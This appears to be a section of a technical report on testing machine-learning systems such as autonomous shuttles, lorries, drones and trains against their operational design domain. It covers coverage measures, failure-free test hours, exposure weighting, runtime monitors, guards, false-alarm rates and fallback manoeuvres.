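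## Testing performance inside the domain

The UN rules and EASA's guidance both call for developers to show that their tests cover the ODD, but neither sets a numerical coverage requirement. A test plan has to cover every kind of condition in the ODD and measure how often the system fails there. These aims conflict because a plan designed to find rare failures mostly tests conditions the system will seldom meet.

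### From conditions to test cases

Testers first divide the ODD into cells, which resemble EASA's small boxes. Each cell has one band of values for each attribute. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a car's brakes, with speed bands of 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. For the campus shuttle, a cell might be "light rain, low sun, cyclist ahead, 10 to 15 mph".

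In conventional software, a band is narrow enough if every value in it gives the same test result, so a test at 35 km/h can replace one at 72 km/h in the same band. Learned components can fail on one image and succeed on a nearly identical one, so Wiesbrock and Großmann relax this "uniformity hypothesis" for them and require only that the probability of failure be the same throughout a cell.

To turn a cell into a test, the tester picks concrete values, say 12 mph and 1.3 mm of rain per hour, and builds a scenario around them in which a cyclist crosses from the left. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34505, 2025) covers this step. Its uses include turning general scenarios into test cases for simulation, track or road, and prioritizing those with high risk or high frequency.

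To get from test results to a failure rate for the whole ODD, the tester weights each cell by its exposure:

overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (exposure to the cell × failure rate in the cell)

Leaving out the weights can change the measured accuracy considerably. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers did their work correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results to match that ratio.

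### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Ten attributes with four bands each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, cells. At one minute per simulation, a computer would need two years to run one test in each cell, and a single test gives very little information about a cell's failure rate. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes 9,326 tests in one cell. Checking every cell this way would take nearly 10 billion tests, even though their calculation accepts a one-in-five chance of each kind of wrong verdict.

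Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten attributes with four bands each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of bands, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair of attributes, so about 30 well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

A smaller case fits on the page. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) mentions an arrangement for four attributes with three values each, which covers every pair in nine tests instead of 81. Applied to the shuttle, it looks like this:

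| Test | Rain | Sun | Road user | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | High | Pedestrian | 5 mph |
| 2 | Dry | Low | Cyclist | 10 mph |
| 3 | Dry | Behind cloud | Service vehicle | 15 mph |
| 4 | Drizzle | High | Cyclist | 15 mph |
| 5 | Drizzle | Low | Service vehicle | 5 mph |
| 6 | Drizzle | Behind cloud | Pedestrian | 10 mph |
| 7 | Light rain | High | Service vehicle | 10 mph |
| 8 | Light rain | Low | Pedestrian | 15 mph |
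| 9 | Light rain | Behind cloud | Cyclist | 5 mph |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their values, but a cyclist appears against a low sun in only one test, at 10 mph. If the shuttle fails to detect a cyclist in those conditions only at 15 mph, when its camera has less time, it still passes all nine tests.

Combinations that the ODD forbids complicate the test design. If the ODD ruled out 15 mph in light rain, test 8 would be invalid. Lowering its speed would leave two pairs untested (low sun at 15 mph and a pedestrian at 15 mph), so the tester would need a tenth test, in dry weather, to cover them.

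The best argument for testing pairs of values comes from conventional products. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017), a thesis, cites a review of 15 years of US medical device recalls. Testing every pair of values could have detected 97% of the defects, every triple 99%, and every set of four all of them.

Learned components may not follow this pattern. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) suggests that object detectors may be sensitive to particular combinations of properties because of their training data or network structure, and notes that a fault can depend on more attributes than the tests combine. Its test tool therefore also searches continuous values for cases that make the vehicle fail. Applying the medical device figures to a neural network would require new evidence.

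Pairwise tests are also a poor way to measure accuracy. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector with sets of images that covered every combination of two, three or four labels. None of the sets reproduced the accuracy the developer had reported, and stricter coverage made the images less representative. The likely reason is that such sets give rare combinations nearly as much weight as common ones.

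In another experiment, they tested a network that recognizes attributes of pedestrians and had a reference accuracy of about 95.5%. Spreading the tests evenly over the labels gave a clearly different estimate. Matching the frequency of each label brought the estimate much closer, and also modelling how labels depend on one another brought it closer still. They drew all the test images from the training data, so the experiment shows that the right weights recover a known average but doesn't show that the network would do as well on a street.

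### Conditions, data and behaviour

A coverage figure means little unless it comes with a statement of what the tests cover. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage for combinations of *t* attributes:

*t*-way coverage = distinct *t*-way combinations in the tests ÷ valid *t*-way combinations in the ODD

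The nine shuttle tests cover 100% of single attributes and pairs, but only 33% of triples and 11% of complete combinations. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that combinatorial methods still lack a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

Data coverage concerns the recordings used for training or testing. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of it by de Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the ODD that recorded scenarios cover. The other is the share of recorded driving that fits the developer's list of scenario categories. A low score on this second measure shows that the list has gaps. If 4% of the shuttle's recorded hours fit no category, someone should review those hours.

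Developers can also compare two datasets directly. Cody and colleagues calculate the share of value combinations in the test data that the training data lack:

missing share = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

Researchers trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map of visual similarity learned by another network. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of images whose pairs of values all appeared in the training data, and 18% of images with at least one pair missing from it. Checking for missing pairs is therefore useful for finding hard cases.

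Coverage is much less useful as proof that a model will work. When images were rotated 90 degrees, the training data contained 91% of the pairs found in them, but the network's accuracy was 17%. In early trials without the similarity map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors, because the other factors hardly change when an image is rotated. Coverage depends on the attributes someone chose, and some failures will not show up in any coverage measure.

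Behaviour coverage concerns what happens during a test. Two runs in the same cell can differ, with the shuttle braking for the cyclist in one and the cyclist giving way in the other. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists scenario, situation and requirements coverage as separate criteria, and notes that situation coverage can record both whether and how often each situation has occurred.

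When a simulator uses generative AI, the tester no longer controls exactly what appears. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a tester requests, those the simulator produces, and those that count as valid evidence. A tester who requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may get a daytime scene with no pedestrians. A simulator glitch may also cause a collision, which is not evidence against the driving software.

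In Cui and colleagues' main trial, which used two driving planners, 304 of 360 runs contained everything the tester had requested and the other 56 contained only part of it. On another set of routes, 74 of 80 runs were complete. Counting requests would therefore have overstated coverage. Cui and colleagues suggest stopping when recent runs add almost no valid coverage and almost no new kinds of failure, provided that the estimated failure rate is precise enough, glitches are rare and no required condition is missing. But the tester sets all the tolerances, so a developer can choose loose ones and stop early while still following the rule.

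### How long to test without a failure

The rule that set the failure-free test hours for the two campuses comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs a test that a system failing at that rate would survive at most 5% of the time:

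(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours, the system must run for about three million hours without failing. That is 342 years for one vehicle, or almost three and a half for a fleet of 100 that never stops. (The 3,000 hours that EASA accepts for a SAIL III drone fit the same rule, with a limit of one loss of control per 1,000 hours.)

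*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) made this calculation well known by applying it to miles driven. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. With 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph, this would take about 12.5 years. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a stricter limit, about half the human rate, and doubles the distance as a safety margin, which brings the total to 844 million miles.

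Kalra and Paddock call their figure a lower bound, because real vehicles will have failures. The required test time rises from 3/*p* hours with no failures to about 4.7/*p* with one and 6.3/*p* with two. Even a system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* hours without a failure.

The rule assumes a steady failure rate and realistic test conditions. It also assumes that failures are independent, that the system doesn't change and that the tester notices every failure. A shuttle that fails to detect cyclists in low sun will probably have several failures in the same week of October, so its failures are not independent. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero, but developers update their vehicles throughout testing.

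In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Strigini (2025) stresses that the RAND calculation assumes an unchanging system and pattern of use. The discussion also includes a good reason to do the calculation anyway, which is that a claim without enough evidence even when every mile is counted as evidence is certainly too optimistic.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5% if the failure rate were above the limit. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to state some confidence in the system before testing begins and then update it with the test results.

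Zhao and colleagues do this cautiously. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is already at or below some very low target ε, and their method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. After *n* hours without a failure, the result is approximately

odds that the rate is below p = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose the limit is one failure per million hours, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the true rate is at most a hundredth of that. About 755,000 hours are then enough to reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) that the system meets the limit, a quarter of the usual requirement. The conference version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), reports a similar saving, from 275 million miles to 69 million. But an assessor who starts with only 50% confidence still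 needs 2.97 million hours, almost the usual requirement.

The method therefore helps those who already have strong evidence. Such evidence is hard to find for a learned component because engineers generally can't prove that its design is correct. Zhao and colleagues look instead to simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

### What happens when the domain grows

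Suppose a system fails once in 10 million hours in clear weather and once in 10,000 hours in snow. Its ODD excludes snow until the developer widens it, after which 5% of operating time is snowy. Weighted by exposure, as for the Level 4 car in snow, the average failure rate becomes

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005095 per hour

The new rate is one failure every 196,000 hours, about 51 times the old rate. Snow accounts for 5% of the time but 98% of the failures.

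In three million hours of clear-weather testing, the system would have had a 74% chance of running without a failure, and that result would have supported a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours. The claim was true of the old ODD, but with snow added, the average failure rate is five times that limit. To bring the average within the limit, the operator would have to hold snow to 0.9% of operating time, or the developer would have to reduce failures in snow to less than one in about 55,000 hours.

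Showing the latter would take about 166,000 failure-free hours in snow if the rate in clear weather is already known, far fewer than three million hours of mixed driving. After widening an ODD, a developer should concentrate testing on the added conditions and weight the results afterwards.

Neyman allocation, a standard formula for dividing up such tests, gives each cell a number of tests proportional to its exposure multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend it but print a version that uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. If a component fails on one image in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in snow, and snow makes up 5% of exposure, the standard formula puts a third of the tests in snow, while their version puts 83% there. For cells with no observed failures, they sensibly enter a small failure rate instead of zero, such as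 1 in 51 after 50 clean tests.

An average can also hide a group of people who bear most of the risk. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average is roughly at the limit, so the system would pass. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately, and regulators could also apply it separately to performance in snow.

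### Modelling how often conditions occur

Two kinds of weather are easy to weight. A whole railway is much harder, because its conditions depend on one another. Wiesbrock's report, published in September 2026, proposes a method for such cases that he calls a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. The kernel method described earlier estimates which conditions belong to an ODD, while a PEON estimates how often they occur. It works as follows:

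1. Engineers describe the ODD as a tree of objects and their properties, with bands for each property. This divides the ODD into cells.
2. They give each property its own overall frequencies, taken from sources such as weather records or railway statistics.
3. They describe dependencies in simple terms, such as "no snow in warm weather" or a curve of temperature against time of day.
4. An algorithm finds joint probabilities that keep the overall frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as possible.
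5. A program draws cells at random according to these probabilities, fills in concrete values and passes the results to a simulator.

Step 4 is the mathematical core. Suppose *F*(*t*) is the typical temperature at time *t*. Many joint distributions of temperature and time have the right overall frequencies, and the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest average distance from the curve:

minimize the sum over all T and t of p(T, t) × |T − F(t)|

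Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, since it resembles moving goods between fixed sources and destinations at the lowest cost. Engineers can add noise if the result follows the curve too closely. The program stores the outcome as a Bayesian network, a graph that gives each property's probabilities given the properties that influence it.

Suppose, for example, that it snows 5% of the time and is cold 20% of the time. If a program sampled snow and temperature independently, 4% of all tests would have snow in warm weather and only 1% would have snow in cold weather. With the rule that snow occurs only in cold weather, 5% of tests have snow in the cold, 15% are cold without snow, and 80% are warm without snow. Engineers need only two frequencies and one rule, which are much easier to maintain than a large table of conditional probabilities.

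The model also gives the number of tests needed. Suppose the limit is one failure per 1,000 tests and the developer expects half that rate. To keep the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the system at 5% each, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 31,500 tests. The failure-free rule requires only 3,000, but it would reject a system with the expected failure rate 78% of the time.

Developers can reuse old test results by assigning each test to a cell and weighting it by how common that cell is in the model. This can correct an unbalanced set of tests, but it can't make up for a cell with no tests. A cell with two tests and a large weight also makes the final figure very uncertain.

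Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a model of automatic train operation, with tracks, signals, stations, weather and two road crossings. The program produced plausible scenes, such as gentle curves on high-speed lines. But the cars in the model move at constant speeds over each time interval and don't slow near the crossings, and many frequencies are uniform for simplicity. Wiesbrock gives no failure rates for an AI system and leaves a full trial and a comparison with conventional testing as the next step, so the main experimental support is still the work on image datasets from 2024.

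Any failure rate from this method applies to the simulated images. It carries over to a real railway only if the detector fails about as often on real images from the same cell, which the demonstration doesn't test. The frequencies must also be right. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of them is better than none, and for average accuracy that is probably true. But for rare dangerous conditions, an error in the frequency causes a nearly proportional error in the failure rate. In the snow example, a true exposure of 10% instead of 5% would nearly double the failure rate.

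### Proving part of the domain and simulating the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that needs less simulation because it uses guarantees that already cover part of the ODD. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and split the system into components. Each component gets a contract, which specifies what the component will do if certain assumptions hold. For example, a laser sensor's contract might be that it measures distance accurately as long as there is no rain or snow.

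Evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. For simulations, the framework uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower bound on the probability of success. When no run fails, this method reduces to the failure-free rule. If one component works with probability at least *p*₁ and another with at least *p*₂, both work with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

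The main saving comes from an operation called a weak merge. Where a proof covers part of the ODD with exposure *a*, and simulations show a success rate of at least *q* in the remainder, the whole has a success rate of at least

a × 1 + (1 − a) × q

With *a* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.95, the result is 96.75%. All the simulation time goes to conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

Vin and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency braking system that takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's guarantee applies when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's when the air is clear. Both conditions hold in 35% of scenes, and in those the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. After eight hours of simulation, the framework guaranteed a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when it ignored the sensor guarantees,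 both with 99.8% confidence. With the sensor guarantees, 15 minutes of simulation was enough to beat the eight-hour result without them.

In the second trial, a simulated drone flew along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. The guarantees covered 53% of scenes. After eight hours, the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system, both at 99.9% confidence. Writing the braking proofs by hand took a long time, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs.

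These bounds are far from what road safety requires. A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in one run out of 18. More simulation would raise it, but not past 99%, because the argument assumes only 99% reliability for the brakes. The simulated camera is also a weak test of how the approach handles learned components. It represents a machine-learning system, but its output is just the true distance plus a little random noise, without the blind spots a trained network might have.

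Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their testing guarantee is sound for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The Scenic program also fixes how often it rains, so a developer who underestimates rain gets a bound that is too high. The framework assumes that the sensor guarantees hold and that all the evidence is independent, which lets it multiply confidence levels. But two sets of simulations that use the same unrealistic model of rain could both be wrong for the same reason. Before relying on such a bound, a developer should run some of the same scenes, including rainy ones, on a test track and check that the sensors' errors match those in the simulator.

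## Detecting that a system has left its domain and responding

Tests inside an ODD show little about what a system does outside it, so a safety case also needs evidence that the system detects when it has left the ODD and responds safely.

### From sensing to fallback

The system senses its conditions, compares them with the ODD, decides whether to act and, if so, carries out the fallback. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues work through this sequence for automated lorries driving between logistics hubs. The lorries' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The safety argument has to show that a lorry identifies the road type and the snowfall correctly, that it classifies a forbidden value as an exit from the ODD, and that this classification triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. The general template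 in their example lacks the last claim, so they have to add it.

The system responds properly only if every step works. If a lorry senses 98% of heavy snowfalls, classifies 99% of those as exits from its domain and completes 97% of the resulting manoeuvres, it responds properly to about 94% of heavy snowfalls. A fault can be as simple as a mismatch of units. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. If the module's lower limit were 3 °C, it would accept a reading of 30, although 30 °F is below freezing.

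Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often lorries in service fail to detect heavy snow and how often a triggered manoeuvre reaches a safe state. If lorries fail to detect heavy snow too often, the manufacturer may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

### Three kinds of monitor

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The table illustrates them with a sign-reading car built for Europe, an example adapted from Hodge and colleagues.

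| Monitor | What it checks | What might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Measured conditions against the stated limits | Satellite positioning places the car in China |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | A sign that hardly appears in the training images |
| Out-of-model-scope | The model's internal values or output, for signs of error | Unusually low confidence about a common sign |

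ODD monitors mostly apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. The other two kinds usually learn what is normal from data. They can catch some failures that happen while every stated condition is within its limits, but they can also flag unfamiliar inputs that the system handles correctly and miss errors on familiar ones.

Researchers often use "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that look inside the model. Dario and colleagues prefer to keep those methods separate, because an alarm based on the model's internal values doesn't show whether the input was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

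*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines guard models, which classify a language model's behaviour as safe or unsafe, with detectors that measure how unfamiliar that behaviour is. A small guard model with such a detector outperformed a guard model 20 times larger without one.

### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them used in training. The network got 20.2% of the images wrong under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

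The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections and rejected anything outside them.

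| Monitors used | Wrong results caught | Wrong results missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them. Together, the monitors roughly halved the share of missed errors, mostly because the network was used less. They rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut missed errors to 12.0%. When the network did run, its results were only slightly more reliable than before.

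The "correct results" that the ODD monitor rejected came from outside the permitted approach, where nobody should rely on the network even if it happens to be right, so counting them against the monitor slightly understates its performance. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

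Adding fog, blur and noise to the images did not change the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor could not detect the difference. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor missed errors in only 1.2% of images, but it rejected almost 95% of the images. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor missed most of these errors (32.7% of all images).

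### Learning a monitor for a black-box system

Sometimes engineers can run a system but can't inspect its workings or say in advance where it will be safe. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, followed up a method from 2022, by Torfah and other co-authors, that learns a monitor from the system's behaviour. In outline, it works like this:

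1. Engineers run the system in many simulated conditions and record where it stays safe.
2. An algorithm learns a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD.
3. Engineers test the monitor against more simulations.
4. They add any wrong predictions to the data as counterexamples, and the algorithm learns a new monitor.

The monitor may use only what the real system can observe, which is why the learned ODD is called "monitorable". A simulator can compute exactly how much glare hides a cyclist, but the campus shuttle can measure only the time, its heading and the brightness of its camera image. The algorithm has to find a combination of these that predicts trouble, such as "late afternoon, heading west, bright image".

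The 2022 work defines an ODD as the conditions in which using a component doesn't endanger the system. That is closer to the effective domain than to the conditions a developer designed for. The learned monitor might therefore stop the shuttle when the sun is low, even though its written ODD permits this, which is an advantage. But the monitor can only learn about glare if the simulator reproduces it realistically.

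Later researchers have tried to learn such monitors from less data and make them warn earlier. A 2024 paper by Junges, Seshia and Torfah, cited in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), uses active learning, in which the algorithm selects the cases it learns from. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) studies monitors that warn before a violation occurs.

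Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe ongoing work on aircraft that starts from a written ODD. They use a single formal model of the ODD both to generate test scenarios, including ones at its edges, and to build the monitor, so the tests and the monitor use the same limits. But any attribute missing from the model will also be missing from both the tests and the monitor.

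### Combining model uncertainty with the causes of risk

A neural network's confidence score usually doesn't account for what engineers know about rain or darkness. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the score with this knowledge for the object detector in an automated valet parking system.

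One method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian behind an obstacle, and traces its causes in a fault tree, a diagram that joins events with AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. The method then links the causes to measurable ODD attributes, each divided into bands. For example, the heavy rain band starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the densest fog band covers visibility below 60 metres.

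The fault tree then becomes a Bayesian network, the kind of probability graph that also stores a PEON. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them. Other parts of the network represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests are, and how uncertain the model is. Monte Carlo dropout estimates the model's uncertainty by running the neural network several times with different units randomly switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

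While the car is driving, it enters the conditions it observes into the network, which calculates an updated confidence score. Suppose that a detection fails if visibility is poor or the model is unreliable, and that these have independent probabilities of 10% and 5%. The chance of failure is

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

If the car detects rain and the chance of poor visibility rises to 40%, the chance of failure becomes 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43%, even if the neural network is as confident as before. The car could slow down at one chance of failure and stop at a higher one.

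The researchers demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a script to change the weather as a car drove with a camera and a laser sensor. The network produced confidence scores during the drive, but the researchers report no detection or false-alarm rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the calculation can run alongside the driving software, but not whether a low score reliably precedes a failure.

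The refined ODD limits also call for caution, because an algorithm learned them from simulation runs and some of the printed rules contradict each other. With the sun angle above 0.19 and moderate vehicle lighting and fog, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is no more than 1.84 cm of rain per hour. Under these conditions, a car doing 60 km/h in light rain is excluded by the first rule and permitted by the second. In heavier rain, the rules permit speeds above 56.64 km/h when visibility is 2,615 metres or less but forbid them when visibility is greater. An engineer should review rules like these before any car uses them.

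### Guards around a learned component

Developers can limit the harm a learned component can do instead of estimating when it will fail. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

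A geofence that ends a drone's flight at the boundary, as in SORA containment, is a good example of detecting that a system has left its domain and responding. The geofence needs only a reliable satellite position and a few lines of arithmetic to compare that position with a map.

A guard against collisions is harder to build. It could calculate the shuttle's stopping distance from its speed and brake if anyone were closer than that. The calculation is simple, but the guard also has to locate the people. If it uses a neural network to do that, its safety depends on learned perception again, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that the system's model of the world has to be accurate and that, from the dependability perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception.

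A second learned system still helps if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the shuttle's main detector and its guard each miss one cyclist in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss one cyclist in a million. But if a low sun causes 10% of the main detector's misses and always makes the guard miss too, both miss about one cyclist in 10,000, a hundred times as many. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns about such common causes of failure, for example when a sensor and its guard use similar input data. It also expects more assurance for guards than for the learned sensor, and says it is reasonable to avoid machine learning in guards altogether.

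Where that is impossible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in learned perception, including different kinds of sensors and software, several layers of defence, and "micro-ODDs", small parts of the ODD that developers can handle separately. Another option is a radar that detects any solid object without identifying it, which has less to learn but may cause a vehicle to brake unnecessarily, for example for a plastic bin that has blown into the road.

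### How often an alarm is right

When departures from the operational design domain (ODD) are rare, a large share of the alarms from monitors and guards can be false. Suppose a shuttle operates for 3,000 hours a year and is outside its ODD for 1% of that time. Its monitor gives an alarm for 95% of the time outside the ODD and 2% of the time inside it. Over the year, the monitor gives correct alarms for 28.5 hours and false alarms for 59.4 hours, so about two-thirds of the alarm time is false.

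| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 28.5 h | 1.5 h | 30 h |
| Inside the ODD | 59.4 h | 2,910.6 h | 2,970 h |
| Total | 87.9 h | 2,912.1 h | 3,000 h |

Only 28.5 of the 87.9 alarm hours are correct, or about 32%. The shuttle spends 1.5 hours outside its ODD without an alarm, which is 0.05% of all operating time. The general formula for the correct share of alarm time is

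correct share = (e × d) ÷ (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

where *e* is the exposure to conditions outside the ODD, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If the shuttle were outside its ODD only 0.1% of the time, the correct share would fall to about 4.5% with the same monitor. A developer who reports only that a monitor "detects 95% of departures" has therefore left out most of what an operator needs to know.

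The 59.4 hours of false alarms could be a few long interruptions or thousands of short ones. If each lasted ten seconds, there would be more than 21,000 a year, or about seven per hour of operation. A supervisor who saw false alarms that often might start to ignore them.

Waiting for several alarms in a row removes some false alarms but delays the response. If readings were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.0008%, but the chance that three readings outside the ODD all trigger alarms would fall to about 86%. In practice, the benefit is usually smaller because a single problem, such as a wet leaf on the camera, can cause a long run of false alarms.

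### Late alarms and conditions that are hard to sense

An alarm at the moment a vehicle crosses the limit is often too late, as Cluitmans points out. Suppose the shuttle's ODD allows up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour, the rain is increasing by 0.5 mm per hour every minute, and the nearest safe stopping place is two minutes away. The monitor has to raise the alarm at 1.5 mm to get the shuttle there in time:

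alarm threshold = ODD limit − rate of change × time needed for the fallback

The margin takes up 40% of the permitted range of rain. Earlier warnings bring more false alarms because, on most days, the rain would have eased before reaching 2.5 mm. A better forecast or more places to stop would allow a smaller margin.

Some conditions give little warning or have no suitable sensor. The ODD in the runway experiment required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor could not check that requirement. A road vehicle may not be able to detect black ice until its wheels slip.

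When a system can't detect a condition directly, developers can sometimes use a substitute. The shuttle can calculate the sun's height from its clock and position, and its operator can avoid ice by keeping it parked when the air is below 3 °C. Developers need evidence that the substitute is reliable, since bridges and shaded roads may be icy even when the air is warmer than that. If no substitute works, the developer has to make the system safe in the condition or restrict operation so that the system is very unlikely to encounter it.

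### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual fallback for a slow vehicle on a campus. On a motorway, a stationary lorry may cause a crash. An aircraft near the runway can't stop in the air, so its safer fallback may be to climb away and try the landing again, or to give control to a pilot who has enough time to understand the situation. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. It also describes systems that slow down or otherwise limit their operation as they approach the edge of the ODD.

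Handing control to another system also has risks. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a switch that disconnects a failing AI system and brings in a trusted one, and notes that switching quickly and smoothly can be a serious technical problem. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss guards that act late or respond crudely by braking.

False alarms make the safety of the fallback more important. Take the earlier system that fails once in 10 million hours in clear weather and once in 10,000 hours in snow, and suppose that it now meets snow, which its ODD excludes, for 1% of its operating time. Without a monitor, it fails about once in 910,000 hours. With the monitor from the shuttle example and a perfectly safe fallback, it fails about once in 6.8 million hours:

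0.9702 × 0.0000001 + 0.0005 × 0.0001 = 0.000000147 per hour

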